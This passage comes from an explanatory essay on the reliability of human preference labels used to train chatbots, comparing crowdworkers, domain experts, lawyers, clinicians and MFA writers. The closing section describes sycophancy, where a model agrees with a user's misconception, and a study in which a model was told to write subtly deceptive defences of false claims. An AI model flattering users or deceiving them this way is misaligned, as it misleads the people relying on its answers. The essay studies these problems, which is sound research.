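| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 57% | 24 | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 61% | 54 | 58% |

The two groups differ most on major errors. An example from the question about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga. Doubting that advice doesn't require a degree, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why the crowdworkers chose the correct answer only 59% of the time. Some may have skimmed the answers, and others may have seen the errors and called a tie anyway. The experts' advantage probably came from reading more carefully, since their degrees had no particular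 connection to the questions.

A single minor error made almost no difference to either group. Raters could catch most of the minor errors, such as the invented name John Zen, only by looking them up, and even then they might reasonably have decided that one such error mattered little in an otherwise useful answer. The experts responded much more strongly to several minor errors, perhaps because each one was another chance to become suspicious.

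The experts were more sensitive to quality than the crowdworkers, but they still favoured length, and both groups penalised short answers by about the same amount. Among crowdworkers, halving an answer's length lowered its score by 121 points, nearly twice the 66-point drop for several major errors. Among experts, it lowered the score by 133 points, about half the 270-point drop for several major errors. As in the earlier rater model, these ratios are safer to compare than the raw gaps.

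The difference matters most when a long, wrong answer competes with a short, correct one. The crowdworkers' ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct answer 58% of the time, while the experts' ratings imply that the short answer would win 69% of the time. If the long answer has only one minor error, it would win about 65% of the time in both groups.

Some of this preference for length is justified, because a 100-word answer usually contains more useful information than a 50-word one. Wu and Aji also point out that the scoring criteria included level of detail, so raters who rewarded longer answers were partly following instructions.

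### Language mistakes and separate scores for accuracy

The crowdworkers penalised bad grammar slightly more than several major factual errors. The experts rated long answers with major errors 216 points below long answers with grammatical mistakes, so they seem to have tolerated bad grammar when the content was sound. Wu and Aji write in their abstract that raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This is true of the crowdworkers, but the experts' ratings don't support it for grammar.

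In a follow-up, Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. When experts judged accuracy alone, one minor error lowered a long answer's score by 90 points, compared with 25 in the overall judgment. Some experts may therefore have noticed the minor errors without letting them decide the overall label. For crowdworkers, the drop was only 30 points for accuracy, compared with 17 overall. Crowdworkers also rated short answers with several major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 versus 963 points).

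Raters rewarded length even when rating accuracy alone. On accuracy, experts rated the short correct answer 140 points below the long correct answer, and crowdworkers rated it 93 points below. Raters may have counted missing detail as inaccuracy, or their accuracy scores may have reflected a general impression that the longer answer was better.

### How much the planted errors can prove

The expert results come from a small sample. The 12 kinds of answer form 66 pairings, and experts judged each pairing about three times on average, while crowdworkers judged each one 80 times. The experts' 83% is therefore inferred from how correct answers and answers with major errors each did against all the other kinds, rather than counted from direct contests between the two. By a rough calculation, the gap between two expert ratings has a standard error of around 60 points. The 204-point difference between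 the groups on major errors is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their differences on single minor errors, length and language could easily be.

The smaller gaps are unstable, as the short answers show. In that group, experts rated the version with one minor error 65 points lower than the correct one, while crowdworkers rated it 32 points higher. It is safer to say that experts are not much better than crowdworkers at catching one small error than to trust the exact figure of 54%.

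Elo scoring also distorts the experts' results. A rating moves by at most 32 points per comparison, and each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, too few for the ratings to settle. The true gaps between the experts' ratings, including the gap for length, are probably about a quarter larger than the published ones.

Answer order could also have affected the experts' results, because they tended to favor the second answer. The crowdworkers judged every pair in both orders, so their own order bias largely cancels out. The experts' bias may not, because they judged a random sample of 200 comparisons.

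The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how much the experts favoured longer answers. The main analysis describes them as the least biased toward length of all the judges, who included two language models. The follow-up reports that, when judging helpfulness, the experts favoured longer answers more strongly than the crowdworkers did, with a gap of 229 points for the experts and 62 for the crowdworkers. The overall ratings support neither account, since the two groups penalised short answers almost equally.

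Most importantly, no subject specialists took part. The experiment shows that careful, well-educated people catch large errors in everyday advice. Testing the value of specialist knowledge requires questions that careful people can't answer without it.

### What a search engine cannot replace

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, comes close to such a test. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field answered correctly 34% of the time, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for problems they identified in retrospect.

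Each question had four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If people who don't know an answer guess at random, the share they really work out is

share worked out = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives 12% for the skilled non-experts and 53% for the specialists. The non-experts had about 15 times as long per question as Wu and Aji's experts had per comparison. Motivation and time alone don't get people far on questions like these. Someone without the background may not know which search terms to use, or may find a relevant paper but be unable to tell whether it applies.

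GPQA was designed to have questions that non-experts would fail, so it exaggerates the usual difference between the groups. Most questions people ask a chatbot are easier to look up. Choosing among four short options also differs from comparing two long answers, where a rater who can't solve the problem might still reject an answer because of a simple contradiction. But even specialists working in their own field got roughly a third of the questions wrong, so a dataset of expert preference labels on very difficult questions will contain many mistakes, even if the experts have plenty of time.

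### When the evidence is on the page

Raters can also make factual mistakes when they don't need outside knowledge. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which raters decide whether a short text is consistent with a source passage. In one example, the passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The text was originally labeled inconsistent, which anyone who reads both can see is wrong.

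Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets, which covered summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. Four language models labelled all 640. When the models' labels conflicted with the original, two experts reviewed the example. These experts were two of the paper's authors, who knew the guidelines well but had no special knowledge of the subjects. They judged each example independently, without seeing the original or model labels, and then discussed their disagreements. The share of original labels they judged wrong ranged from 6.2% in the paraphrase dataset to 21.2% in the dialogue dataset.

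The researchers also had three Mechanical Turk workers label each example in a subset of 400. They required workers to explain each answer and replaced clearly invalid work, but the workers still agreed on only 60.5% of judgments. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's does but allows more than two raters, was 0.07. Workers who completed more examples did better, though their quality still varied. These workers had only minimal screening, unlike the German speakers who matched an expert on TikTok comments after passing a qualification round.

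The paper describes the language models' agreement as close to that of experts, but most of its agreement figures are not directly comparable. GPT-4's kappa of 0.71 measures its agreement with itself under four prompts, across all 640 examples. The experts' kappa of 0.49 before discussion covers only the 222 examples whose labels were in dispute, which were harder. On these examples, the experts agreed more than the four models, whose kappa was 0.39, and the crowdworkers, whose kappa was practically zero. Discussion raised the experts' kappa to 0.85. Discussion can produce agreement on a wrong answer, but in this task each expert could point to the sentence that settled the matter.

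Correcting the labels changed how nine models ranked on the task. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on these datasets, fell from second to eighth. In MultiPref, switching from experts' labels to crowdworkers' did not change the ranking of models. Nahum and colleagues' procedure favoured the language models, however, because experts rechecked an original label only when the language models disagreed with it. Every correction brought the labels closer to the models' own, and mistakes that the models shared with the original labels went uncorrected. Some of the models' improvement therefore came from the method, although the experts could keep the original label and often did.

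The crowdworkers had all the information they needed for this task, so a lack of specialist knowledge doesn't explain their poor results. Careful reading and a shared understanding of "consistent" would have been enough. Training and better pay could plausibly produce both, so trained contractors are a reasonable choice when a developer can show them the evidence next to the claim.

### Laypeople and clinicians judging health advice

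Several researchers have asked clinicians and laypeople to judge the same chatbot answers to health questions. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer. Based on their combined ratings, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low.

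The researchers then chose 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 written by doctors. In one experiment, 96 online participants each read ten of these without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. Participants therefore rejected 13% of the answers that physicians doubted and 5% of those that physicians approved. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice.

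One question shows why a layperson might have trouble judging the answers. A patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. The doctor answered no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that doctors treat it by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3's hedge sounds responsible, so a reader without medical training has little reason to question it.

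The physicians' ratings are not a perfect standard either. An answer could fall into the low-accuracy group because most of the physicians marked it "maybe" accurate, so it may not have contained a definite falsehood. The physicians also appear to have known that the answers came from an AI. Three of them also rated the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and scored the AI's answers significantly lower on accuracy. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference between the two. Some of this contrast may be due to differences in how strict the individual raters were. But if knowing the source lowered the scores, the physicians were biased against the AI's answers, and laypeople missed fewer real errors than their ratings imply.

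Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer 30 medical questions from Reddit. Five physicians, mostly residents, and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians reported invented facts in less than 1% of their ratings for each model, but they still saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and urgency. They rated ChatGPT highest, whereas the laypeople rated the three models about equally.

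The laypeople didn't necessarily miss errors, because the two groups answered different questions. The physicians scored medical qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored how understandable, usable and trustworthy the answers were. For ChatGPT, answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. For Gemini, laypeople trusted the more accurate answers more. Trust can therefore rise with accuracy, but training only on how easy answers were to understand might have made ChatGPT's medical advice less complete.

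Laypeople can also recognize when an answer fails to deal with a patient's situation. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients compared physicians' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. On messages about medical decisions, 49% of the panel's ratings of the chatbot's replies were untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies. The panel also found the chatbot's replies less complete. On requests for general information, its trust ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Patients may notice when advice about their treatment is too vague, even if they can't check the medical facts in it.

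### Choosing between the same two answers

Most of these health studies asked for scores on single answers. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) comes closer to preference labeling. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each answered 25 prompts on diet and 25 on mental health, all written for the study. Ten registered dietitians judged the pairs of answers on diet, and ten clinical psychologists judged those on mental health. For each subject, ten laypeople from Prolific judged the same pairs. GPT-4 also judged the pairs.

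The laypeople agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of choices in both subjects. The dietitians agreed with it on 64%, and the psychologists on 60%. Because each choice had only two options, laypeople and professionals must have disagreed with each other on at least 16% of choices about diet and 20% of those about mental health. The real rates could be much higher, because the two groups may have disagreed with GPT-4 on different pairs. In MultiPref, Jha also found that AI judges agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts.

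The professionals' written reasons show that some of the disagreement was about facts. One dietitian rejected a misleading statement about the risk from carbohydrates. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave a user a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often did not mention such problems. Besides accuracy, the professionals liked answers that were brief, kind and clear about when to see a professional. The psychologists worried that too much detail might alarm or confuse a client, while GPT-4 tended to treat detail as a strength.

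So professional training can affect the final decision as well as the ability to spot a false claim. A psychologist who has seen patients diagnose themselves from the internet may give a premature diagnosis much more weight than a layperson would, even if both notice it. That probably helps when the user is a patient, but some differences between experts and laypeople then come from professional priorities rather than better fact-checking. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* didn't separate these two causes, and 25 prompts per subject is a small sample for measuring either one.

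### Agreeing on the winner but not on the errors

Professionals can choose the same answer without agreeing on what is wrong with the other one. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about drug treatment. Three evaluators, ranked in the paper as beginner, advanced and expert, judged 70 pairs of answers and preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of them.

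The three evaluators agreed far less on which answers contained false information (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49) than on which answers they preferred (0.94). The beginner reported errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39, so the number of answers flagged didn't rise steadily with expertise. The expert also reported errors in 12 of the physicians' answers, compared with four for the beginner. The expert may have known more or may have been stricter, but there was no independent answer key to determine which.

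Evaluators may have preferred the physicians' answers so consistently because those answers were better in several ways at once. An evaluator who missed a wrong dose might still have preferred the physician's answer for being more relevant or better written. The label would then be right, but not because of the dose. If the two answers were equally relevant and well written, missing the wrong dose could lead the same evaluator to choose the wrong answer.

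## Confidence, length and style

Raters rely on confidence, length and polish when they can't check the content or aren't willing to spend the time to check it. Experts can check faster and more reliably, so they should need these cues less. But their training may also teach them to react to cues that others don't notice.

### When checking isn't worth the time

Suppose a cue points to the better answer with probability v and takes no time to use. Checking the content finds the better answer with probability q but takes t minutes. If a rater would spend up to m minutes to turn a wrong label into a right one, checking is worthwhile when

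m × (q − v) > t

In an invented example, a crowdworker comparing two chemistry answers might be right 60% of the time after checking (q = 0.6), because searching doesn't help much without a chemistry background. If the more confident answer is also right 60% of the time (v = 0.6), checking gains nothing, and even a conscientious worker does just as well by picking that answer. A chemist might be right 95% of the time after checking (q = 0.95). If a correct label is worth ten minutes of effort (m = 10), the chemist should be willing to check for up to 3.5 minutes. If the check takes ten minutes, the chemist will pick the more confident answer too.

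Experience can also make a cue seem more reliable. A senior lawyer may have found that longer memos usually cover more exceptions, and that colleagues who write without hedging have usually done the research. But those lessons come from human writers, who struggle to write fluently and at length about things they don't understand, while a language model can do it easily. Once a reward model has learned a cue, training adds that cue to good and bad answers alike, which makes it less informative. Raters may not notice the change, because they rarely find out which of their labels were wrong.

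### Errors in confident answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of confidence using an earlier generation of models. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. A third asked for simple words suitable for a child, and a fourth for the technical vocabulary of an expert. A fifth version had no instruction about tone.

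Crowdworkers from Prolific judged 1,500 of these answers. One group marked errors, a second scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The authors carefully marked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers marked with each kind of error and leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

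| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Misstates the request: crowdworkers | Misstates the request: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

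Crowdworkers marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, while Hosking and colleagues found twice as many errors in the authoritative answers. Crowdworkers marked errors a little over half as often as the authors did in cautious answers, and about a tenth as often in authoritative ones. The authors suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

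A confident tone seems to have made crowdworkers less alert to factual errors, but technical vocabulary did not. Crowdworkers marked about as many errors in technical answers as in simple ones, and the authors found somewhat fewer in the technical ones.

The authors' percentages imply small samples, with errors in 14 of 57 authoritative answers and 6 of 48 cautious ones, so the gap could be due to chance. The crowdworkers' rates appear to cover all the answers, roughly 300 per version before refusals, so they are more precise. The evidence that crowdworkers became less suspicious of confident text is therefore stronger than the evidence that confident text was less accurate. Even if all versions had contained equally many errors, the crowdworkers' marks would still show a bias toward confidence.

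The crowdworkers' instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues also combined several workers' marks by majority, so a worker who took the time to find an error could be outvoted by others who hadn't. With more time, the workers' marks would probably have been closer to the authors' own.

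Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), more strongly than complexity did (0.53). Raters may have rewarded assertiveness, or answers that were good for other reasons may have sounded more assertive to them. Weak evidence suggests that RLHF training strengthens the pattern. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score, but the two models differed in many other ways.

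In a separate experiment with 900 answers, a refusal lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. As an attention check, the researchers showed raters answers that belonged to a different question. Raters marked more factual errors in these answers, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question, apparently because a bad overall impression affected their judgment of the facts. When raters checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely. A developer may therefore be able to increase the weight of accuracy by changing what it asks raters to do, without hiring different people.

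The study's authors did the careful marking themselves, knowing its hypothesis and having no particular qualification in sloe gin or product specifications. The results show how much crowdworkers missed, but not whether a specialist would also be swayed by a confident tone.

### Length and formatting among lawyers and doctors

The clearest measurement of a length effect among specialists comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 51 practicing lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 commercial legal tasks at three levels of quality, following instructions to vary features such as depth, precision and nuance. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 66.9% of comparisons. But the higher-quality document was also longer in 99.3% of them, so the researchers couldn't tell which feature the lawyers were responding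 to.

They then invited lawyers back to judge some of the pairs again. The "excellent" document stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent document by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve lawyers completed 300 of these comparisons. The excellent document won 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% of the original comparisons.

Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part associated with length (L) and a remainder (Q):

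before = 50% + Q + L
after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the excellent documents was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the remaining share.

The length effect may not be entirely bias. A longer legal document may cover more exceptions, and the model may have used the extra space for useful analysis. In the original comparisons, however, the size of the length gap hardly mattered. The lawyers chose the higher-quality document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% of the time when it was largest. The researchers note that this is consistent with lawyers noticing which document was longer but not by how much.

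The lawyers also worked quickly, with a median time of 1.92 minutes per comparison. In half the pairs, one document was longer than the other by about 600 words or more, which alone take over two minutes to read. Each lawyer compared the same three documents in different pairs, so they had sometimes already read one of them, but they can't have checked much of the law.

Clinicians show a similar but less certain pattern. In *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of language models based on clinicians' preferences, the answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, about 15% longer than the answers they rejected. After the researchers adjusted for formatting and for which model wrote the answer, length no longer predicted the choice. The amount of bold text and the use of lists did, but headers and citations did not. Longer answers probably contain more lists, so the two effects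 are hard to separate, and the estimate for length was imprecise. The lack of a citation effect doesn't mean that the clinicians opened the sources.

Adjusting for style changed the ranking of models only slightly. Ratings with and without the adjustment correlated at 0.96, although the top-ranked model fell to third. As with reversals between rater pools, a cue can influence many individual labels without changing most of a leaderboard.

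Length can also complicate studies that weren't designed to measure it. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians scored AI answers about diabetes above other clinicians' answers, without knowing who had written them. The two sets differed markedly in length, so better advice may not fully explain the AI's higher scores.

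Doctors sometimes prefer shorter answers, however. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited a language model's replies to patients typically shortened them, reducing the average length from 356 characters to 264. Someone who would shorten an answer before sending it might still choose the fuller of two finished answers, especially if they can't shorten either one.

None of these studies had laypeople judge the same pairs, so they can't show whether specialists give length less weight. Wu and Aji's experiment compared two groups and found that both penalized short answers to a similar degree, but its experts were well-educated generalists. A better design would use pairs that differ in only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for structure, jargon and length, among other features, with 300 Prolific participants per study. For vagueness, three of its authors judged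 the pairs instead, because the questions often required specialist knowledge, so no feature was judged by both kinds of rater. No published experiment appears to have varied only the confidence of an answer and shown both versions to specialists and laypeople.

### Two groups of readers judge fiction

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is a large comparison of trained and untrained raters on the same pairs of creative writing passages. For the study, 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the passage's content.

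The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of texts, so each model had learned from one author's books and not just from samples in a prompt.

The 28 MFA writers then judged passages, but never their own. Each pair of one human and one AI passage went to three of these writers and about 20 of the 516 college-educated readers recruited through Prolific. Nobody was told which passage came from an AI. Raters saw only the two passages when judging writing quality, but also saw a passage by the real author when judging fidelity to that author's style. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

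| Judgment | AI text | Readers | Odds ratio for AI | Implied share choosing AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Prompted | MFA | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Quality | Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | MFA | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Quality | Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fidelity | Prompted | MFA | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Fidelity | Prompted | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
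| Fidelity | Fine-tuned | MFA | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fidelity | Fine-tuned | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. They divide the odds that readers chose an AI passage by the odds that they chose a human one. With only two passages to choose from, the second number is the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The share who chose the AI passage is therefore

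share = √OR / (1 + √OR)

This formula reproduces the probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for fine-tuned text. For prompted text, an odds ratio of 0.13 means that MFA readers preferred the human passage by nearly three to one. The paper overstates this as a six- to eight-fold preference.

MFA readers rejected most of the prompted AI passages, while general readers slightly preferred them for quality. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its passages, though the MFA readers' preference on quality was small and uncertain, with a confidence interval of 52% to 63% for the share favoring the AI.

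The general readers' kappas are close to zero, so they barely agreed on which passages were better. They preferred AI slightly overall, but their individual opinions varied widely. MFA readers agreed much more, which suggests a shared standard.

Working conditions may explain part of the difference. MFA readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, and general readers earned about $15 an hour. Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. These requirements removed the most careless work but didn't make the two groups equally careful.

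### The penalty for AI-sounding prose

Chakrabarty and colleagues say the MFA readers changed their minds because the fine-tuned passages lacked the stylistic habits that mark text as AI-written. They ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

In the comparisons with prompted text, MFA readers' odds of choosing a passage for quality were about 0.13 times as high when it had the highest detection score as when it had the lowest. On fidelity, the odds fell by a factor of 6.3. General readers did not penalize detectable passages, and on quality their odds of choosing one were about 1.8 times as high.

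These figures add little separate evidence, since they almost exactly repeat the earlier odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. Pangram separated prompted AI text from human text nearly perfectly, so testing whether MFA readers disliked detectable text was almost the same as testing whether they disliked the AI passages. The result can't show whether they disliked those passages for sounding like AI or for being badly written.

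The penalty shrank after fine-tuning, but this is also hard to interpret. Only one of the 30 fine-tuned passages (3%) was detectable, so readers had hardly any AI-sounding text left to penalise.

The cliché analysis comes closer to identifying what the MFA readers disliked. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, two of the authors checked the lists independently, and only expressions that both accepted counted. A mediation analysis then estimated the share of the link between detectability and preference that cliché density accounted for. Among MFA readers, that share was 16.4% for prompted text and 1.3% after fine-tuning, which is not distinguishable from zero. Together, the three style features in the analysis accounted for 25.4% of the link before fine-tuning.

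Clichés may therefore explain part of the MFA readers' dislike of prompted text, but the researchers' measurements leave about three quarters of the link unexplained. The paper's abstract says readers changed their preference because fine-tuning removed such quirks, a stronger claim than these percentages support.

### Better judgment or a different cue

The MFA readers may have recognised weak writing that general readers missed, then changed their votes because fine-tuning improved the writing. In the earlier rater model, they would have a larger a (sensitivity to quality). Or they may have learned to dislike anything that sounds like a chatbot, and fine-tuning removed that sound. In that case, they would have a new b_k, a weight on a cue that general readers didn't use. Fine-tuning could change both the quality and the cue, so the odds ratios don't separate these explanations.

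The readers' written reasons give some support to the first one. In a passage about a man who comes out by email, GPT-4o compared possible subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three MFA readers preferred the human version. Two objected to the tarot cards and two to the spaghetti, and one complained that the last line explained what the passage had already shown. Other people can read the passage and judge whether these complaints are fair. All three readers then preferred the fine-tuned version to the same human passage, mostly for its distinctive voice. But the researchers chose these examples, and people's explanations don't always match what caused their choices.

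General readers also chose the AI passages more often after fine-tuning, especially for fidelity, where the AI share rose from 51% to 80%. They hadn't penalised AI-sounding text before, so removing a cue that bothered only MFA readers can't explain their change. Fine-tuning must have improved something that both groups could see. On quality, the MFA readers' change was about 2.4 times as large in log odds, which could be because they were more sensitive to the improvement or because fine-tuning removed the cue.

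The second explanation also has some support. MFA readers' judgments of quality and fidelity had a correlation of 0.64 for prompted text, which fell to 0.39 after fine-tuning. The general readers' correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that a recognisable AI style had lowered both of the MFA readers' judgments. However, a clumsy metaphor can make a passage both worse and less like the author's writing, so a careful judge might produce the same pattern.

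The MFA readers had also written the human passages, so they were judging the work of people with similar training and possibly a shared taste for restraint. The two sets of AI passages differed in more than fine-tuning. The prompted passages came from three models and covered all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30. GPT-4o also corrected grammatical and logical errors in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them.

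A better test would change one feature at a time. An editor could replace the clichés in the prompted passages, leave the structure and content alone, and show the results to new MFA readers. If their votes moved most of the way toward the fine-tuned result, clichés would be the main cause. If the votes hardly moved, the readers probably had other objections. Adding clichés to the human passages would test the reverse.

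Researchers could also tell some readers that a passage was written by a human and others that the same passage was written by AI. If MFA readers liked it less with the AI label, they would be reacting to authorship and not just to the prose. Asking readers to guess the author after each choice would show whether they tended to reject passages they suspected were AI-written, even when they guessed wrong.

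Even these tests wouldn't settle whether clichés deserve a penalty. Many readers consider a cliché bad writing in itself, so removing one may both improve quality and eliminate a cue. Answering that question would require evidence other than readers' immediate verdicts, such as whether people keep reading a longer text or remember it a week later.

### When a difference in taste is an error

The fidelity judgments can be partly checked for correctness, because readers could compare both passages with the real author's work. If the prompted AI passages were less like the author's work, the general readers who saw no difference were wrong. The quality judgments have no comparable standard, so although MFA readers chose the prompted AI passages 27% of the time and general readers 57% of the time, neither figure is an error rate.

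One way to separate taste from error is to ask whether the rater would withdraw the label after learning something they consider relevant. A rater who chose a confident answer would usually change their mind on learning that it was false, but one who enjoys an elaborate metaphor can hear an MFA reader's objections and still enjoy it. For length, the result depends on what the extra text contains. A lawyer who chose the longer memo might change their mind if the extra pages were padding, but not if they covered a real exception.

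A label's usefulness also depends on whose preferences the developer wants to predict. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider general readers broadly representative of people who buy books. They also cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. Labels from MFA readers might therefore give worse predictions than general readers' labels for a company building a public writing tool, but better ones for a literary magazine. Combining equal numbers of labels from both groups would give the prompted AI passages a 42% win rate on quality, which describes neither audience well.

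A difference in taste can also reflect a difference in information. Someone who reads a single passage may find its imagery fresh, not knowing that the model uses similar images in thousands of others. An MFA reader who has seen many such passages may be tired of them. If general readers would also change their minds after seeing more of the model's writing, a label based on one pair poorly predicts what they would want from a model they use every day.

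## Answers that agree with the user

A rater who learns that an answer is false may still prefer it if it agrees with the user. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user when correction or qualification was needed, and a rater who knows the user is wrong may see this as kind or tactful.

### Not knowing and not minding

Suppose a user writes that a sample must have at least 30 observations before the central limit theorem applies, so their study of 25 patients is useless. The theorem says, roughly, that averages of large samples follow a bell curve even when the data don't. One answer agrees and tells the user to recruit five more patients. The other explains that 30 is a rule of thumb, and that 25 may be plenty for fairly symmetric measurements while very lopsided ones may need hundreds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) included the claim about 30 among the misconceptions they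 used to test crowdworkers and reward models in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

A rater may choose the answer that agrees with the user because they don't know the user's claim is wrong, or because they know but find the correction pedantic or discouraging. Expertise directly addresses only the first reason. In the earlier rater model, a degree in statistics can restore the quality term without changing the weight b_k on agreement.

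A third rater shares the user's mistaken belief. This rater thinks the agreeing answer is the accurate one, so the quality term has the wrong sign, and being more careful makes the rater wrong more often. Experts can hold such beliefs too. Many researchers who use statistics learned the rule of 30 in a methods course, whereas most laypeople have never heard of it.

If k, n and m are the shares of a rater pool who know the claim is wrong, have no view and share the mistake, then

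P(chooses the agreeing answer) = k·s + n·u + m·w

where s, u and w are the chances that each kind of rater chooses it. The table uses invented shares, with s = 20%, u = 50% and w = 90%.

| Rater pool | Know it is wrong | No view | Share the mistake | Choose the agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 10% | 80% | 10% | 51% |
| Researchers who use statistics | 30% | 10% | 60% | 65% |
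| Statisticians | 90% | 5% | 5% | 25% |

In this example, hiring researchers makes the labels worse, but a loosely worded requirement for a "relevant degree" would admit them along with the statisticians. Even if everyone in the pool knew the truth, they would choose the agreeing answer 20% of the time, because that is the rate among people who know the truth and don't mind it.

An expert may also have a stake in the answer. Sharma and colleagues' list includes the claim that medical providers treat patients impartially regardless of weight. A physician may be more willing than a layperson to accept the claim because it reflects well on the profession.

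### Judging misconceptions without looking them up

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated one and asked for a comment. A language model wrote one paragraph refuting the claim and, when told to deceive the reader subtly, another defending it. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of each defence and used a reward model to pick the best. They describe no such selection for the refutations, so the test compared a carefully selected defence with an ordinary refutation.

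Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for 1,330 judgments in all. The workers had passed a screening process but received minimal instructions. They saw the prompt and the two answers and said which answer was better. The researchers told them not to check outside sources.

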